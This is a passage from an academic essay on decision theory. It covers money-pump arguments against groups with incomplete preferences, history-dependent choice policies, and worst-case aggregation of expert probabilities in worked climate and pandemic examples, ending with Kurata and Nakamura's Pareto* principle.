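Nothing in the group's ranking forces it to accept these offers. If it stopped after the first swap, the broker would simply have exchanged B for A. A cautious group would refuse even that swap, because it can't lead to anything better than A and might lead to A-minus. But *Money-Pump Arguments* turns this caution against the group with a longer series of offers. With our workshops, they could be:

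1. Keep A for a €50 fee, or go on.
2. Keep A for a €100 fee, or go on.
3. Take B for free, or go on.
4. Keep A for free, or take B for a €50 fee.

At the fourth offer, the group might choose either option. At the third, it therefore takes B, because going on might lead to B with a fee and can't lead to anything it ranks above B. At the second, it might pay €100 to keep A or go on and get B, since it doesn't rank these. So if it rejects the first offer, it might end up paying €100 instead of €50, and it can't expect anything it ranks above keeping A for €50. It pays the €50, although it could have kept A for free.

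### Never taking something worse than what you turned down

Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, as Thornley points out, and both of these rely on the assumption that the group ignores offers it has already rejected. If the group instead adopts a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, it will refuse A-minus after swapping A for B. In the longer series, a group that has refused to pay €50 for A won't later pay €100 for it, and one that has turned down B won't take B with a fee. The group can safely reject the first offer, and it ends up with A or B for free.

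The policy doesn't make the group act against its own ranking, as long as the group foresees every offer and its strict preferences are transitive. The group goes on to a later choice only if that choice could lead to an option that is not worse than any it is turning down, and the policy permits it to take that option. The policy could make the group act against its ranking only by excluding another option that the group prefers to the permitted one. But the policy excludes an option only if it is worse than something the group has turned down. By transitivity, the permitted option would then be worse than that same thing, so the policy would have excluded it too.

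Surprises can break this guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob swap A for B, and B's roof unexpectedly starts to leak. They can stay in B or move to A-minus, and both would now rather move. But each option is worse than A, which they turned down, so the policy forbids both, and they would have to make an exception.

Even without surprises, the policy makes the group's choice depend on its history. Alice and Bob may choose either B or A-minus if they never had A, but they must keep B if they swapped A for it, even though their options and preferences are the same in both cases. The policy therefore violates separability, as McClennen's resolute choice does, though it requires less of the group.

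Gustafsson replies, as he does to resolute choice, that the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost once the group has B. The group doesn't rank B above A-minus, so it can't be irrational to take A-minus. An agent may stick to its plan when it doesn't prefer to depart from it, but Gustafsson finds it hard to see why departing would be irrational. He also thinks it makes no difference if the group is certain that it will keep B, because his argument for caution depends on which later choices would be irrational, not on which ones the group expects to make.

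This is a good reply to the claim that rationality requires the policy, but it is a weaker reason for a group not to adopt the policy anyway. A committee that writes the policy into its rules and follows them won't pay the €50.

The policy is harder to justify to Alice. When the broker offers A-minus, she prefers it to B, and the fact that the group once had A gives her little reason to stay near Bob. The order of the offers also matters. If Bob can get the group to swap A for B, he can then use the policy to block a return to A that carries a fee, but not a free one.

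### When the group must still act

A group has to choose even between options it doesn't rank. One simple rule is to keep what it has unless everyone prefers a change. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule for individuals who are unsure of the probabilities. Keeping what they have protects Alice and Bob from both pumps because they never leave A. But the rule favours Alice only because the workshop was near her to begin with, and a committee that must give a kidney to one of two patients can't use it.

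Levi would limit the group to options that are best under some acceptable weighting of its members' utilities. Suppose the group can give Alice a utility of 1 and Bob 0, give Bob 1 and Alice 0, or give them 0.4 each. Alice and Bob disagree about how to rank every pair of these options, so unanimity excludes none of them. Levi's rule excludes the equal option, because under any weighting at least one of the others has a weighted average of 0.5 or more. A committee that dislikes leaving anyone with nothing might reasonably want to keep the equal option.

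If members share values and disagree only about the facts, the group can use a cautious rule to rank the options they disagree about. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, study a decision maker who takes advice from several experts. If every expert expects one policy to do better than another, the decision maker prefers that policy. Otherwise, it finds the lowest expected value that any expert's probabilities give each policy, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. These two steps can't conflict, because if every expert expects one policy to do better than another, its lowest expected value is also higher.

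In their main example, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. All the experts give low sensitivity a probability of 1/3. Their probabilities for medium sensitivity range from 1/6 to 1/2, and they assign the remaining probability to high sensitivity. Policy F is worth 10 if sensitivity is low or high and 0 if it is medium. Policy G is worth 10 if sensitivity is medium or high and 0 if it is low.

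Every expert expects 6.67 from G. The expert most pessimistic about F gives medium sensitivity a probability of 1/2 and expects 5 from it, so the decision maker chooses G. Now suppose that, before the policy takes effect, the decision maker will learn whether sensitivity is high. If it isn't, the experts' updated probabilities for low sensitivity range from 0.4 to 2/3.

| | Worst case for F | Worst case for G |
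|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 5 | 6.67 |
| If sensitivity is high | 10 | 10 |
| If sensitivity isn't high | 4 | 3.33 |

The decision maker chooses G, although it knows that it won't prefer G after the news and may prefer F. If it can switch to F for a small fee, it will pay when sensitivity isn't high. It then does worse than if it had chosen F at the start, and it never does better.

Such reversals come from using worst cases when the experts disagree. The expert who is most pessimistic about G after the news gave medium sensitivity a probability of only 1/6, but also gave high sensitivity 1/2, which is good for G. Before the news, these two opinions offset each other. Once the decision maker learns that sensitivity isn't high, only the unfavourable one still matters. Unanimity alone doesn't cause reversals, because if every expert will prefer F whatever the news, they all prefer F beforehand.

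### Adding opinions that no expert holds

Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by adding more beliefs. The decision maker takes one expert's probabilities for what the news will be, and combines them with other experts' probabilities for what follows each piece of news. Each combination gives an outcome x in branch i the probability

P₀(branch i) × Pᵢ(x given branch i),

where P₀ and each Pᵢ can come from different experts. A set of beliefs is rectangular if it already contains every such combination. The overall worst case then consists of the worst case in each branch, so a policy with the best worst case in every branch also has the best worst case beforehand.

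For example, the decision maker can combine one expert's probability of 1/6 for high sensitivity with another's view that, if sensitivity isn't high, the probability that it is low is 2/3. This gives low sensitivity a probability of 5/9 and medium sensitivity 5/18. G is then worth only 4.44, while F's worst case remains 5, so the decision maker now chooses F both before and after the news. But it does so because it considers a probability of 5/9 for low sensitivity, when every expert says 1/3. Adding only some combinations may not be enough to make its choices consistent. If it added only the combination of 1/2 for high sensitivity and 0.4 for low sensitivity if it isn't high, it would still choose G before the news and F after learning that sensitivity wasn't high.

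The drawback is more serious in their example of a pandemic. A new virus might be deadly, a false alarm or a known seasonal flu. Locking down will make the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open will make it popular only if it isn't. Every expert gives a deadly virus a probability of 1/3 and so favours staying open. But their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. The government will later learn whether the virus is the flu, and if it isn't, the worst-case rule favours a lockdown.

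To avoid changing its mind, the government adds the missing combinations. One of them puts the probability of a deadly virus at about 96%, so the government's worst-case chance of being popular is about 4% if it stays open and 12% if it locks down. It locks down from the start, against the advice of every expert. Their unanimity isn't spurious, since they share the same aim and agree on the only probability that matters for the choice.

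The government's decision also depends on what it expects to learn. If the first test would show whether the virus was deadly, the experts' beliefs would already be rectangular, because they all give a probability of 1/3 to the virus being deadly, and the government would stay open. But if the government has to choose a policy before either test and can't change it later, the policy's possible outcomes are the same whichever test is used, so it is hard to see why the type of test should matter.

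The government could avoid these problems by following one expert, or by pooling all the experts' probabilities geometrically, as Dietrich recommends. Either way, it would have to act on a single set of probabilities, and people often judge options by their worst cases because they don't trust any single set.

### Members who reserve judgment

The experts in these examples have definite probabilities, but each member in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* considers a range of them. A member ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well under every probability in that range, and otherwise withholds that judgment.

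Kurata and Nakamura add to ordinary Pareto a principle they call Pareto*, under which the group may rank X at least as high as Y only if at least one member does. This is just Pareto for strict preferences when members can compare everything. When they can't, Pareto* treats their lack of a judgment as a reason for the group not to make that judgment either.

This can give too much influence to members' failure to rank options. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 for the first state. At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, and at 0.2, Bob does. So neither ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform, and Pareto* forbids the group to do so. But with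 equal weights, the reform's total value is −40 in both states, compared with 0 for the status quo.

Ann and Bob consider the same range of probabilities, but different probabilities in that range lead them to withhold the same judgment. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under Pareto*, if members' tastes are sufficiently diverse, the group can give weight to more than one person only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise, the group must follow one person's tastes, even if all members consider the same range.

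They avoid this by restricting Pareto* to shared tastes. Another version allows different tastes, but each member contributes one probability, and everyone must prefer Y to X under all of them. Ann and Bob's agreement fails this test because Bob clearly prefers the status quo under the probability that makes Ann hesitate. Both versions allow the group to use a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

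But even these restricted versions can conflict with a complete ranking. If members share the same tastes and none can compare X with Y, the group may not rank either at least as high as the other. Kurata and Nakamura suggest that the group could first form an incomplete ranking and then choose by another rule, such as comparing worst cases. This brings back the reversals that Bastianello and colleagues wanted to prevent.

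The group can't always remove those reversals by adding beliefs. If all members consider the same set of probabilities, Pareto and Pareto* together require the group to use exactly that set, even if both principles apply only when members have the same tastes. Suppose each climate expert considered the whole range of probabilities in the example. If the group added the combinations it needed for consistency, it would violate Pareto among people with the same values and beliefs.
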